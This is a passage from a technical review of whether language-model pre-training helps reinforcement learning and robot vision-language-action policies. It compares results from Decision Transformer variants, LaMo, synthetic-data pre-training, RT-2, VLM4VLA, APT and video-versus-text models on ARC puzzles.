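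The paper also reports that training converged three to six times faster, but its table of training times gives smaller figures. The Wikipedia model needed 36 to 48 minutes to come within two points of its best score, while the Decision Transformer needed about three hours, so the Wikipedia model was 4.2 to 4.6 times faster. GPT-2 was 2.2 to 2.7 times faster. The Decision Transformer ran on its original code and the language models ran on new code, so some of the difference may come from the software. Counting training steps with all the models in the same code would have been more informative.

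Freezing also worked badly here, reducing the Wikipedia model's scores by 19% to 39% on the three datasets the researchers tried. Letting the network use 60 past steps instead of 20 made almost no difference, with or without text training. These tasks were therefore a weak test of whether Wikipedia had mainly taught the network to find patterns in long histories.

Reid and colleagues nevertheless foresaw a time when "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL". They suggested that language and trajectories are both naturally ordered in time, while an image must be cut into rows to become a sequence.

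### LaMo and training with little data

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, couldn't reproduce such a consistent advantage. In their tests, the Wikipedia method did worse than a plain Decision Transformer on all three Atari games they tried with complete datasets. It also did worse in Kitchen, where a simulated robot arm must complete a series of household tasks, scoring 21.7 on one dataset compared with 52.8 for the plain Decision Transformer.

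Their own method, LaMo, changes far less of the language model. It starts with GPT-2 and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}, \quad r \ll \min(d,k)$$

Take a square matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns. Changing it freely means training 589,824 numbers. With $r = 8$, the two thin matrices contain only 12,288. LaMo adapts the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values in each attention head, and trains 0.7% of the whole network. It also replaces the single-layer inputs and outputs with small neural networks, and it can keep predicting text throughout training:

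$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{decision}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}, \qquad \lambda \in \{0, 0.1, 1\}$$

The table gives average scores. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a standard offline method that estimates the value of each action. The sparse-reward tasks are Kitchen and a simple reaching task, where the policy earns a reward only when it achieves a goal.

| Tasks and share of the data used | Decision Transformer | Wikipedia method | LaMo | CQL |
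|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, all | 36.5 | 23.8 | 47.9 | 10.6 |
| Sparse reward, 1% to 50% | 16.7 | 17.9 | 31.1 | 11.0 |
| Three simulated bodies, all | 57.9 | 61.6 | 63.3 | 63.1 |
| Three simulated bodies, 0.5% to 10% | 39.4 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 51.3 |
| Three Atari games, all | 182.6 | 78.2 | 226.0 | 189.1 |

LaMo's advantage was largest when data were scarce. On Walker2d with 0.5% of the recordings, it scored 66.9, compared with 16.7 for the Decision Transformer. With all the recordings, the scores were 73.3 and 70.2. KAT's advantage over trained policies also shrank with more data.

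But LaMo differs from a plain Decision Transformer in its adaptation method, input and output layers, and loss, as well as its starting weights. Training only 0.7% of a network itself protects against overfitting, which is worst with little data. In separate tests, LaMo did worse when the researchers trained all the weights, when they froze all the transformer layers, and when they used single-layer inputs and outputs. Continuing to train LaMo on text prediction clearly helped in Kitchen but made little difference elsewhere. So GPT-2's weights can be useful for control, but the gain depends heavily on how the rest of the policy is built and trained, and we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from language.

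### Words, sequences or weights

Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, tried to separate the possible causes. They initialized a policy with GPT-2's weights and trained it on 20,000 demonstrations in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the policy is given goals such as putting two apples in the fridge. The policy chose actions such as "grab apple" rather than controlling joints, so the experiment is closer to planning than to motor control.

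The policy beat simpler networks by 43.6% on novel tasks, which required combinations of goals that it hadn't met in training. That figure says little about text, because none of the simpler networks was a transformer. The researchers therefore changed one part of their own policy at a time:

| Policy | Success on familiar tasks | Success on novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 87.6% | 58.2% |
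| Random starting weights | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| Text weights, frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Inputs averaged instead of kept as a sequence | 74.0% | 2.0% |

Keeping the inputs as a sequence mattered most. Starting from text-trained weights added 11.2 points on novel tasks but nothing on familiar ones. The network could fit the demonstrations just as well from random weights. Text training only helped it recombine what it had learned.

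The researchers then scrambled the vocabulary, so that a goal about putting a fork on a table became "brought wise character trees fine yet". With all 20,000 demonstrations, the policy succeeded on 58.8% of novel tasks with scrambled words and 58.2% with normal ones. With 500 demonstrations, it succeeded on 18.6% with scrambled words and 22.2% with normal ones. Familiar meanings seem to have helped a little when data were scarce, but the policy could learn new meanings with enough demonstrations.

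This is good evidence that text-trained weights can help even when word meanings play no part. It doesn't show that the weights had to come from text, because Li and colleagues tested no other kind of pre-training.

### Inside the trained networks

In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) examined how this kind of training changes a network internally. The study compared GPT-2, ImageGPT and a randomly initialised network on the three simulated bodies. GPT-2 scored 79.5 on Hopper and the random network scored 67.7, but the two tied on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The internal analysis used a single random seed, so its details are tentative.

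Training changed GPT-2's weights less than the random network's, but it changed GPT-2's internal activity more. This is possible because a change in an early layer affects the activity in every later layer. GPT-2's activity also contained less information about the states and actions than the random network's did, so its better score on Hopper probably didn't come from representing them more fully. Takagi suspected that something in the unchanged weights was responsible.

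The image model may instead have failed because its gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, were so large that the training code kept cutting them to the maximum allowed size. A few parameters in one layer dominated the gradients, which left little useful information for the rest of the network. Shi and colleagues later put ImageGPT into LaMo's training setup, where it averaged 113.6 over six Atari tests, compared with 117.7 for the plain Decision Transformer and 165.6 for LaMo. Image pre-training gave no average benefit, but it no longer caused a general collapse in performance. The earlier score of 3.7 is therefore weak evidence that language and motion share a structure that images lack.

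Takagi's most interesting test removed the past. The networks received only the current step, with no earlier states or actions.

| Body | GPT-2, current step only | Random start, current step only |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.7 | −0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| Walker2d | 69.0 | 69.1 |

GPT-2 also reached a high score much sooner in training. Swapping a single block of GPT-2 into the random network sped up early learning on Hopper for every block except one. Takagi concluded that text training had given the network some "context-like information" that made up for the missing history.

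A simpler explanation is that GPT-2's weights may have been easier to train from. CQL also chooses its actions from the current state alone, and it scored 58.0 on the same Hopper dataset in the results that Reid and colleagues list, so the current state evidently contains enough information for a reasonable policy. A network that scores no better than random actions has therefore probably failed to train. In any case, the benefit on Hopper can't have come from continuing a pattern in past motion, because the input contained no past motion.

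### Random numbers instead of Wikipedia

If text-trained weights mainly make training easier, data with no linguistic content might do the same. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this with a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain had 100 states, each represented by a token. For each state, the researchers drew 100 random values $v_1, \ldots, v_{100}$ and turned them into the probabilities of the next state:

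$$p_j = \frac{e^{v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_k/\tau}}$$

With the default $\tau = 1$, this chain has very little structure. If the random values lie between 0 and 1, the most likely next state is at most 2.7 times as likely as the least likely one. The probabilities then range from about 0.6% to 1.6%, so even a predictor that knew them exactly would usually guess the next state wrong.

The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next token in these sequences, then trained it as a Decision Transformer. They used 12 datasets, adding a four-legged body called Ant to the three earlier bodies, and ran every condition 20 times on each dataset. They averaged the scores from the end of training, whereas Reid and colleagues had reported the best score reached during training. In a real offline problem, nobody could identify that best score without running the policy.

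| Pre-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia, 80,000 updates | 69.9 |
| Markov chain, 1,000 updates | 70.5 |
| Markov chain, 20,000 updates | 73.6 |
| Chain that depends on the last five states | 71.8 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |

Pre-training on Wikipedia raised the average by 2.2 points, while pre-training on Markov chain data raised it by 5.9 and took only 3% as much computation. Giving the chain longer dependencies, which would make the data slightly more like language, didn't improve the result. Chains with a vocabulary of 100 or 1,000 states also did better than one with 100,000.

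The last row of the table is its strongest evidence against a pattern prior, because random tokens helped at least as much as Wikipedia. Each token is independent of the others and all 100 are equally likely, so the best prediction is always 1% for each. These sequences have no regularity to continue, and training on them does not reward induction heads.

Two Hopper datasets also supplied almost half of the total gain from Markov-chain pre-training, much as two had supplied half of GPT-2's gain in the earlier study. On one Hopper dataset, pre-training on Wikipedia raised the score from 81.0 to 94.0, and pre-training on independent tokens raised it to 98.7. Random initialization seems to work particularly badly on Hopper, and several kinds of pre-training fix this.

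The researchers then repeated the experiment with CQL, which uses a simple feed-forward network without attention. The network had to predict an invented next state $s'$ from an invented state $s$ and action $a$, by minimising

$$J(\theta) = \sum_t \lVert f_\theta(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

For each pair $(s, a)$, the best possible output is the average of all the states that followed that pair. If the next state is independent of the pair, these averages converge to the same point as the data grow, so the network learns little more than to output that point for every input. Pre-training on such data still raised CQL's average score from 78.0 to 83.7, and pre-training on data with some structure raised it to 84.9. The pre-training took about five minutes on one GPU.

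A network can hardly transfer a useful skill from such a task. The researchers suspect that the pre-training makes later optimisation smoother, but they haven't shown how. The scale of the weights is a plausible explanation, because Lu and colleagues had already recovered much of GPT-2's benefit on some tasks by copying only the statistics of its weights.

Artificial data may be unusually effective in this setting. Their value for training language models is disputed, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that they never beat ordinary text when the two shared a computing budget.

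### What remains for language

Given the synthetic-data result, the Wikipedia experiment provides little evidence that pre-training on language in particular helps a policy learn. Claims about much larger policies need the same comparison with weights trained on meaningless data.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit from language pre-training. A three-layer network trained for six hours on Wikipedia is a very poor language model, and the main comparison used complete datasets, where a prior matters least. LaMo achieved its gains with a larger model, and they were greatest when it used a small fraction of the data.

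Shi and colleagues ran a control that comes close to answering the objection. They trained two networks with GPT-2's design, one on Wikipedia articles and the other on the same articles with the words shuffled, which keeps the frequency of each word but destroys grammar and meaning. Both networks were competitive with the plain Decision Transformer but fell short of LaMo on some tasks. The researchers took this as a sign that better language ability leads to better motor control.

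However, LaMo's GPT-2 had learned from far more text than either of these networks, so its advantage could come from longer training of any kind. Comparing normal with shuffled text is a cleaner test, but the researchers describe those two results together and don't claim a consistent difference. They would probably have emphasised a large advantage from normal word order if they had found one.

Later work uses larger models and handles several tasks at once. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that LaMo improved learning on single tasks but argues that good starting weights can't make up for scarce data. Its method also uses the language model to generate extra training trajectories, and any gain from those would not come from the starting weights.

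*Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a more direct test. Its main system uses a billion-parameter language model to process a description of the task and choose actions. The researchers compared its zero-shot performance with that of two alternatives on simulated robot tasks from Meta-World. One used the same architecture with frozen random weights and trained only low-rank additions. The other used a 0.6-million-parameter Decision Transformer trained from scratch, with CLIP's text encoder processing the task description.

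The frozen random network earned an average reward of 917, well below the 1,104 of an earlier system. This was an unfair test of a random start because the low-rank additions relied on untrained features, so the result supports language weights less strongly than it appears to. The tiny Decision Transformer earned 1,218. That was about 61% of the main system's improvement over the earlier one, which implies that the main system earned roughly 1,290.

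So most of the improvement didn't require a language model to choose the actions. The remaining gap could come from text training or from using a network more than 1,000 times larger. But both successful versions used a text-trained component to interpret the task, so language may have been more useful for telling the robot what to do than for working out how to move.

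## How much does language training contribute to vision-language-action models?

A modern vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a far better language model than one trained on Wikipedia for a few hours, and it uses that model to process both camera images and instructions. Several studies have found that the same policy does much worse when it starts from random weights. But the pre-trained weights come from training on both images and text, and most of the experiments remove both kinds of training at once.

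### From a text model to a robot policy

Before robot training begins, developers connect the text model to an image encoder and train the two on pictures with captions and questions. The image encoder turns each small patch of a picture into a vector, and a connecting layer converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. In the notation of *TurboVLA* (2026), the language model $F_L$ then computes

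$$h = F_L\big([\,P_v(E_v(v)),\ \mathrm{Tok}(x)\,]\big)$$

where $v$ is the camera image, $E_v$ the image encoder, $P_v$ the connecting layer and $\mathrm{Tok}(x)$ the word vectors of the instruction. So the "language" layers of a VLA process the scene too, which matters for interpreting the experiments below.

The policy still has to turn $h$ into motion. RT-2 did this by dividing each part of a movement, such as the change in x, into 256 bins and giving every bin its own token. If a gripper can move up to 5 cm in either direction at each step, moving 1 cm forwards falls into bin 153, and the model predicts that bin's token as it would predict the next word.

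Many newer VLAs use a separate action network, often called an action expert, which outputs continuous numbers. A common way to train one is flow matching. The training program mixes a recorded chunk of actions $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network $v_\phi$ learns the direction from the noise to the actions:

$$a^\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \lVert v_\phi(a^\tau, \tau, h) - (a-\epsilon) \rVert^2$$

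To control the robot, the network starts with noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps to produce a smooth chunk of actions. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) describes two ways of connecting such a network to the VLM. In GR00T N1, the VLM passes the network a compressed plan, while in π0 the two exchange information at every layer. A simpler design uses a small feed-forward network that takes one vector from the VLM and outputs the actions directly.

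Language models are trained to predict tokens, so if skill at continuing token sequences transferred to motion, models that output actions as tokens should have an advantage. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared token and continuous outputs using the same VLM and training data. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks for a humanoid, the token version succeeded 45.0% of the time and three continuous versions succeeded between 48.9% and 53.8% of the time. On tasks with a small arm called WidowX, the token version scored 35.6% and the others about 65%.

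These tokens came from FAST, which compresses a chunk of actions into a short code of a kind that language models have not been trained on. *VLA-0* (2025) reports that a VLM with an unmodified architecture can match other designs. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against FAST than against the pattern prior.

### What RT-2 compared

RT-2 is still the best-known evidence that web training helps a robot. Its developers trained versions with 5 billion and 55 billion parameters on demonstrations from an office kitchen, then tested them with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments. In co-training, the model continued to train on web tasks, such as answering questions about pictures, while it learned from the robot data.

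| Size | Training | Average success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | From scratch on robot data | 9% |
| 5 billion | Pre-trained, then robot data only | 42% |
| 5 billion | Pre-trained, then co-trained | 44% |
| 55 billion | Pre-trained, then robot data only | 52% |
| 55 billion | Pre-trained, then co-trained | 63% |

Pre-training added 33 points at the smaller size. Co-training added 2 points at that size and 11 at the larger one, probably because it kept the model from forgetting what it had learned from the web.

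The 9% is a poor measure of what a policy can learn without web-scale pre-training, because 5 billion randomly initialized weights are hard to train on one laboratory's demonstrations. RT-1, an earlier policy with 35 million parameters, learned from the same kind of robot data and averaged 32% in these conditions, although its image encoder had already learned from labelled photographs. The pre-trained 5-billion-parameter model's advantage over RT-1 is about 10 points, compared with 33 over the version trained from scratch.

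On familiar tasks, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time and the two main versions of RT-2 scored 91% and 93%. Pre-training made no measurable difference to motions the robot had already practised, which is consistent with it supplying knowledge rather than motor skill. However, RT-2's developers didn't test the contributions of text and pictures separately.

### VLM4VLA: one recipe for many models

RT-2 used proprietary models, and later VLAs differed in so many ways that nobody could tell how much the VLM mattered. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, addressed this by turning nine open VLMs into policies with the same recipe. Each policy receives one camera image and an instruction, followed by a special query token. A small network reads the VLM's output at that token and converts it into a chunk of actions:

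$$\text{actions} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{VLM}([\text{image},\ \text{instruction},\ \text{query}])\big)$$

The new parts make up less than 1% of the parameters. The policy isn't given joint positions, so it can't learn to predict actions from the robot's state while ignoring the image.

The researchers used three simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, the policy trains in three scenes and then attempts sequences of five tasks in a fourth scene with different colours. The score is the average number of tasks completed per sequence. SimplerEnv takes policies trained on recordings of a real WidowX arm and tests them on four tasks, such as stacking cubes. From LIBERO, the researchers used only the long tasks. They also trained three of the models from random weights on Calvin and SimplerEnv.

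| Model | Calvin, pre-trained | Calvin, random start | SimplerEnv, pre-trained | SimplerEnv, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

Starting from random weights lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 2.475 completed tasks per sequence on Calvin and by 32.25 percentage points on SimplerEnv. These losses are large and consistent across models.

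These estimates of pre-training's benefit may still be too large, because Zhang and colleagues trained the randomly initialized networks with the same settings as the pre-trained ones. They tried several learning rates, but the sweep they report used only pre-trained models. Fine-tuning normally calls for small updates, and a network that starts from random weights may need larger ones. Rothermel and colleagues' results with GPT-2 showed how much the learning rate can matter.

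### Better VLMs, but not always better robots

Zhang and colleagues found that VLMs with greater general ability tended to make better policies on only one of three benchmarks. If knowledge from web training is what helps, the benefit should be more consistent. The study measured general ability mostly with questions about images, and its correlation with success at control was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. A Qwen model with 31 billion parameters did no better on Calvin than one with 2 billion.

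Nine models are too few to distinguish the two negative correlations from zero. The researchers also had to approximate the general ability of PaliGemma and Kosmos, which were evaluated on different tests. Each SimplerEnv score rests on only 96 trials, so chance can easily move it by 5 points. The results show that general ability doesn't reliably predict control performance, though it may still have some predictive value.

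Ye and colleagues found a clearer relationship when they trained one policy on several benchmarks at once and changed only the starting weights.

| Starting weights | LIBERO | WidowX tasks | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 24.8% | 28.8% |
| Florence-2 | 93.2% | 53.4% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.5% | 65.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 97.8% | 70.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.2% | 71.3% | 56.1% |

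Newer models generally did better here, but Florence-2 is much smaller than the others, so its lower scores may reflect its size as much as its training. The differences among the three Qwen models are modest, and their order changes on RoboCasa. Both studies found a much bigger difference between random weights and any pre-trained model.

A third study, *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, also found a large gap, which depended partly on the action network. With a small feed-forward network, policies scored 26 to 29 points lower on three benchmarks when they started from random weights than with pre-trained weights. With a larger diffusion network, which also refines noise into actions, they scored 22 or 23 points lower. On RoboCasa, for example, the random start scored 20.3% with the small network and 30.1% with the large one. Some of the apparent value of pre-training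 therefore comes from pairing it with an action network too small to learn much on its own.

### What the freezing tests measure

Zhang and colleagues also froze parts of the VLM while training the policy. Freezing the image encoder reduced the smaller Qwen model's Calvin score from 3.86 to 2.86 and halved its success on SimplerEnv. Freezing the word embeddings, the table that turns each token of the instruction into a vector, lowered the Calvin score by less than 0.01 and success on SimplerEnv by about 1 point.

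They then tested whether the encoder did poorly only because simulator images look artificial. Before training the policy, they trained Qwen3-VL to predict action codes from photographs of a real robot. With the encoder frozen during policy training, the policy succeeded on 27.6% of SimplerEnv trials without this extra stage, 28.0% when the stage had updated only the language layers, and 45.7% when it had updated the encoder too. Image features that are good for answering questions evidently leave out details a robot needs, even in real photographs.

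This is good evidence that the image encoder is the bottleneck, but it leaves open how much language training contributes. Freezing a component measures how much it has to change, not how much its earlier training helped, and a component could be so well trained that freezing it does no harm. PaliGemma shows that this test can be misleading. With its pre-trained image encoder frozen, it scored 0.50 on Calvin, lower than the 1.13 it reached when every weight started out random and could be trained.

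The word embeddings are also a small part of the language model. Most of what the model learned from text is in the layers that process the embeddings, and the researchers never froze those layers alone.

### Why random weights can't isolate text

Starting from random weights removes both the text and image training and whatever makes pre-trained weights easier to optimise. Some smaller policies got this second benefit even from pre-training on random tokens. None of the three initialisation studies resets only the language layers or includes a VLM pre-trained on meaningless data.

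Resetting the language layers would show whether their training on text helps a policy that already has a trained image encoder. It might not remove all the influence of text, because the image encoder may have learned from captions. Without that experiment, the best evidence comes from studies that remove or change the language component in other ways.

*TurboVLA* removes the large language model. It processes the image and the instruction separately, with a lightweight encoder for the instruction, and the two sets of features then interact before an action decoder produces the next chunk of actions. According to *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (Thiagarajan, Anirudh and Balaji, 2026), it scores 97.7% on LIBERO, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. So a large language model isn't necessary for high scores on that benchmark. But LIBERO is a weak test, since even the random network trained by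 Ye and colleagues reached 77.5%, and a policy that meets unfamiliar objects might need a larger model.

*LangForce* (2026) took another approach and trained a VLA on humanoid demonstrations without instructions. The model still succeeded on 44.6% of RoboCasa trials, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the model could usually infer the task from the image. On the same benchmark, pre-trained weights outperform random weights by almost 30 points, and understanding instructions can hardly explain that gap. Most of it must come from better visual processing, easier optimisation or some other benefit of the pre-trained weights.

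The language layers may themselves contribute to visual processing. Thiagarajan and colleagues further trained a VLM to judge possible grasps. For each object, they took a successful grasp and generated alternatives, some of which missed by only millimetres. The model received the scene and one proposed grasp, described the contact between the gripper and the object, and gave a score. The image encoder was frozen, so only the language-model layers changed. The researchers then dropped the grasp-judging task and trained a policy from the new weights.

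The policy completed 4.54 tasks per sequence on Calvin, up from 4.36. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies factors such as camera angle and instruction wording, success rose from 87.0% to 88.8%. The improvement was largest for changes in camera angle (3.0 points) and smallest for reworded instructions (0.8 points). With only a tenth of the demonstrations, the overall gain was 6.9 points.

Pairing each grasp with another grasp's description and score made the policy worse than no extra training, so extra optimisation alone did not produce the benefit. Removing the images also removed the benefit, although the researchers ran that test only once. The language layers therefore matter for robot control, but in this experiment they helped by relating a gripper to the shape of an object in a picture. The experiment does not show how much the layers' original text training contributed.

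*LA4VLA* (2026) instead starts by training a policy without images, on 33,000 episodes cut from robot demonstrations, each pairing a short instruction with actions. Further training with images produced better policies than standard training under comparable settings, especially when the test images were altered. The ability to connect words to movements seems useful in its own right, but the policy learned it from robot data.

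### How robot training can damage the backbone

A VLM might contain useful knowledge that it loses when trained to control a robot. Training passes the error in the predicted actions back through the action network into the VLM, called the backbone. The action network's weights are random at first, so the updates that reach the backbone are partly noise. These updates can overwrite the backbone's knowledge before the action network has learned anything useful.

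*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* shows that overwriting matters, although the extra data were questions about locating objects. The researchers trained a VLM on these questions before training the policy. LIBERO success was 92.4% without this extra stage. It rose to 95.6% with low-rank adaptation, which changes the weights only slightly, but fell to 90.5% when the researchers updated all the weights on the same data. On RoboCasa, the score was 49.5% without the extra stage, 50.4% with low-rank adaptation, and 45.0% with all the weights updated.

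Training on extra robot data can lower a model's success rate. Ye and colleagues first trained their VLM on about 233,000 trajectories from a collection covering many robots, then trained it on RoboCasa. Success fell from 53.8% to 27.8%. The extra training may have damaged the backbone, or the other robots may have used different conventions for their actions. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, data from a more closely matched, two-armed robot improved RoboCasa scores, and low-rank updates again worked better than full ones.

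One remedy, called knowledge insulation, is to stop the action network's updates from reaching the backbone. The backbone then needs another way to learn about robots.

### Writing actions in words

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) teaches the backbone to describe actions in ordinary language. A program adds up the movement over a chunk of actions and converts it into a phrase such as "move left 5 cm" or "tilt forward 45 degrees", so no person has to label the data. A 1 cm movement that RT-2 might have written as 153 becomes "move forward 1 cm", which uses words and numbers the model has already learned.

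The phrases are only for training. Writing them out while the robot moves would be too slow, so a separate action network reads the backbone's internal features and issues commands 25 times a second. The total loss combines the two tasks,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the phrases. Knowledge insulation ensures that only the phrases train the backbone.

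The researchers tested the policy on three robot arms that weren't in its training data, with two tasks per arm and 20 trials per task. It averaged more than 50% success without further training, about twice the rate of the best alternative. Publicly released VLAs, including π0.5, failed on all three arms.

The fairest comparisons used the same architecture and training data and changed only what the backbone learned to predict. On an arm in the training data, the version that learned to predict phrases beat the one that learned to predict FAST codes by about 15 points. A version that followed *VLA-0* and wrote actions as digits learned to predict almost no movement. On recordings from unfamiliar arms, the average error in predicted actions was 0.151 with phrases, 0.168 with FAST codes and 0.189 when the backbone learned no actions.

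This is the most direct evidence so far that language helps a VLA control a robot. The model's knowledge of words is useful here because words like "left" describe motion the same way for every arm, whereas a code learned from one set of robots may not work on others. Skill at extending sequences can't easily explain the result, since FAST codes are sequences too.

However, the phrases are also coarser than the codes, describing the overall movement in whole centimetres without the details of how the arm gets there. A coarse target might transfer better between robots even without words. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the coarse targets but replace "left", "forward" and the other words with arbitrary symbols, much as Mirchandani and colleagues did with digits. If the advantage disappeared, it would have depended on the meanings of the words.

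### Training the action network first

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the damage to an imbalance in robot data. A demonstration may contain hundreds of images, each with its own action, but only one instruction. An untrained action network can reduce its error quickly by learning which action usually goes with each image, so training does little to make it use the instruction. This shortcut fails when someone asks for a different object in a familiar scene.

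APT splits the problem using Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\,\mathcal{L}(\ell \mid v, a)$$

The first factor describes which actions are plausible for the scene $v$, and the second describes how well the instruction $\ell$ fits each of them. In the first stage, the researchers freeze the VLM and train the action network on images and actions without instructions. They then add the instructions, along with new layers to process them, and train the policy on the full data. The action network has already learned to produce plausible actions by then, so its updates should do less damage to the VLM.

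They tested this on a pick-and-place task with different combinations of the two remedies. The table gives success rates.

| Training | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together from the start | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Knowledge insulation only | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Action network first, with insulation | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
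| Action network first, then everything | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Success with unseen objects rose from 56% to 84% when the action network was trained first, while insulation alone barely changed it. The VLM presumably already had knowledge about unfamiliar objects, but ordinary robot training had made it harder to use. Comparing against a model trained from scratch can't reveal this problem, because it measures only the part of the prior that remains usable after robot training.

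LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, swaps the positions of objects or changes which object the instruction names, so a robot can't succeed by repeating a practised motion. π0 scores about 94% on LIBERO but scored 0% on LIBERO-PRO, where π0.5 averaged 11% and APT 27%. On a real arm, with 30 demonstrations per task, APT succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with unseen objects and containers, and π0.5 succeeded in 9. APT follows new instructions better than π0.5, but 27% is a low score for tasks that differ from the training data by one object or position.

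### Past motion

VLM4VLA also leaves out past motion, so it can barely test whether a language model's skill at extending patterns transfers to action. When Ye and colleagues added the two previous camera frames to their policy, six of seven scores fell. That skill might be more useful if the model received past positions as numbers instead of images. APT gives its policy a record of recent actions, but it does so through the action network, which starts from random weights and has to learn from robot data how to use the record.

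## Are images and video a better starting point than text?

Training on images and video could make a model better at extending patterns, or it could add perception without changing that skill. It could also supply a different prior, knowledge of how things move and touch each other, which would make text much less important for control.

Researchers could give a text model and the VLM built from it the same abstract sequences, without pictures, to test whether training on images strengthens pattern skill or only adds perception. ARC offers less direct evidence, because researchers can present the same puzzle as digits or as a picture.

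### The same puzzle as text and as a picture

ARC puzzles are visual, but *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did best on 100 of them when the grids came as text alone. Models that received images struggled badly.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) suggests why. An image conveys the overall layout of a grid well, but models often misread single cells. In a 20×20 grid, for example, a model may confuse the cell at (5, 7) with its neighbours. ARC accepts only a perfect answer, so one small error can fail the whole task. A model that reads each of the 400 cells correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would read the whole grid correctly less than 2% of the time.

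A low score on images can therefore come from poor perception rather than poor skill with patterns. Combining pictures and text worked better than using either alone, so the pictures helped models notice structure that was hard to find in the digits.

Perception is less of an obstacle for a network designed to process images. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a vision transformer to turn a picture of the input grid into a picture of the output grid. It started from random weights, learned only from ARC data, and trained further on the examples in each new puzzle. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 45% for the Tiny Recursive Model. The result shows that a visual design suits these puzzles, but it is not evidence for pre-training on natural images, which the network never used.

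### A video model against a text model

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan et al., 2025) compared two pre-trained models of similar size, the 5-billion-parameter video generator CogVideoX1.5 and the text model Qwen3-4B. For the video model, the researchers turned each puzzle into a short clip that showed the input grid in the first half and the correct output in the second. They gave the text model the same grids as text. They fine-tuned both models with low-rank adaptation.

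| Test | Video model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, two attempts per puzzle | 16.75% | 8.00% |
| ARC, one attempt per puzzle | 12.50% | 6.75% |
| Connecting two points on a grid, 100 training examples | 87.0% | 20.5% |
| Connecting two points on a grid, 3,000 training examples | 99.0% | 79.5% |

The video model also did better on four of five visual games, including Sudoku. The text model was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because text contains so much chess.

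The video model's advantage depended on whether the problem was one- or two-dimensional. Neither model was consistently better on one-dimensional cellular automata, in which a fixed rule computes each new row of black and white cells from the row before. On two-dimensional versions such as Conway's Game of Life, the video model needed far fewer examples. Video pre-training therefore seems to have taught the model more about spatial layout than about continuing sequences in general. A gripper's path, written as three integers per step, is closer to the one-dimensional case.

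Each model worked in the format that suited it, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of pre-training from the effect of format. It also tested fine-tuning instead of in-context learning.

### Visual skills that come from text

Text-only models have some of the skills that visual tasks require. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then attached a ready-made image encoder to each model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures, using one million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction examples. As a baseline, some versions skipped the text stage. Average performance on 16 visual benchmarks generally rose with the amount of training text.

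The researchers also trained 16 models, each on one kind of text. The models that did best on a group of tests covering spatial understanding, counting and visual puzzles had learned either from text heavy on reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or from text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. A little visual description was enough, but adding more reasoning-heavy text kept helping.

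Perception depended more on the image encoder and training with images. This fits VLM4VLA's finding that the image encoder was the main bottleneck in robot policies. Training on text seems to build reasoning skill that carries over to images, and training on images supplies the perception needed to use it.

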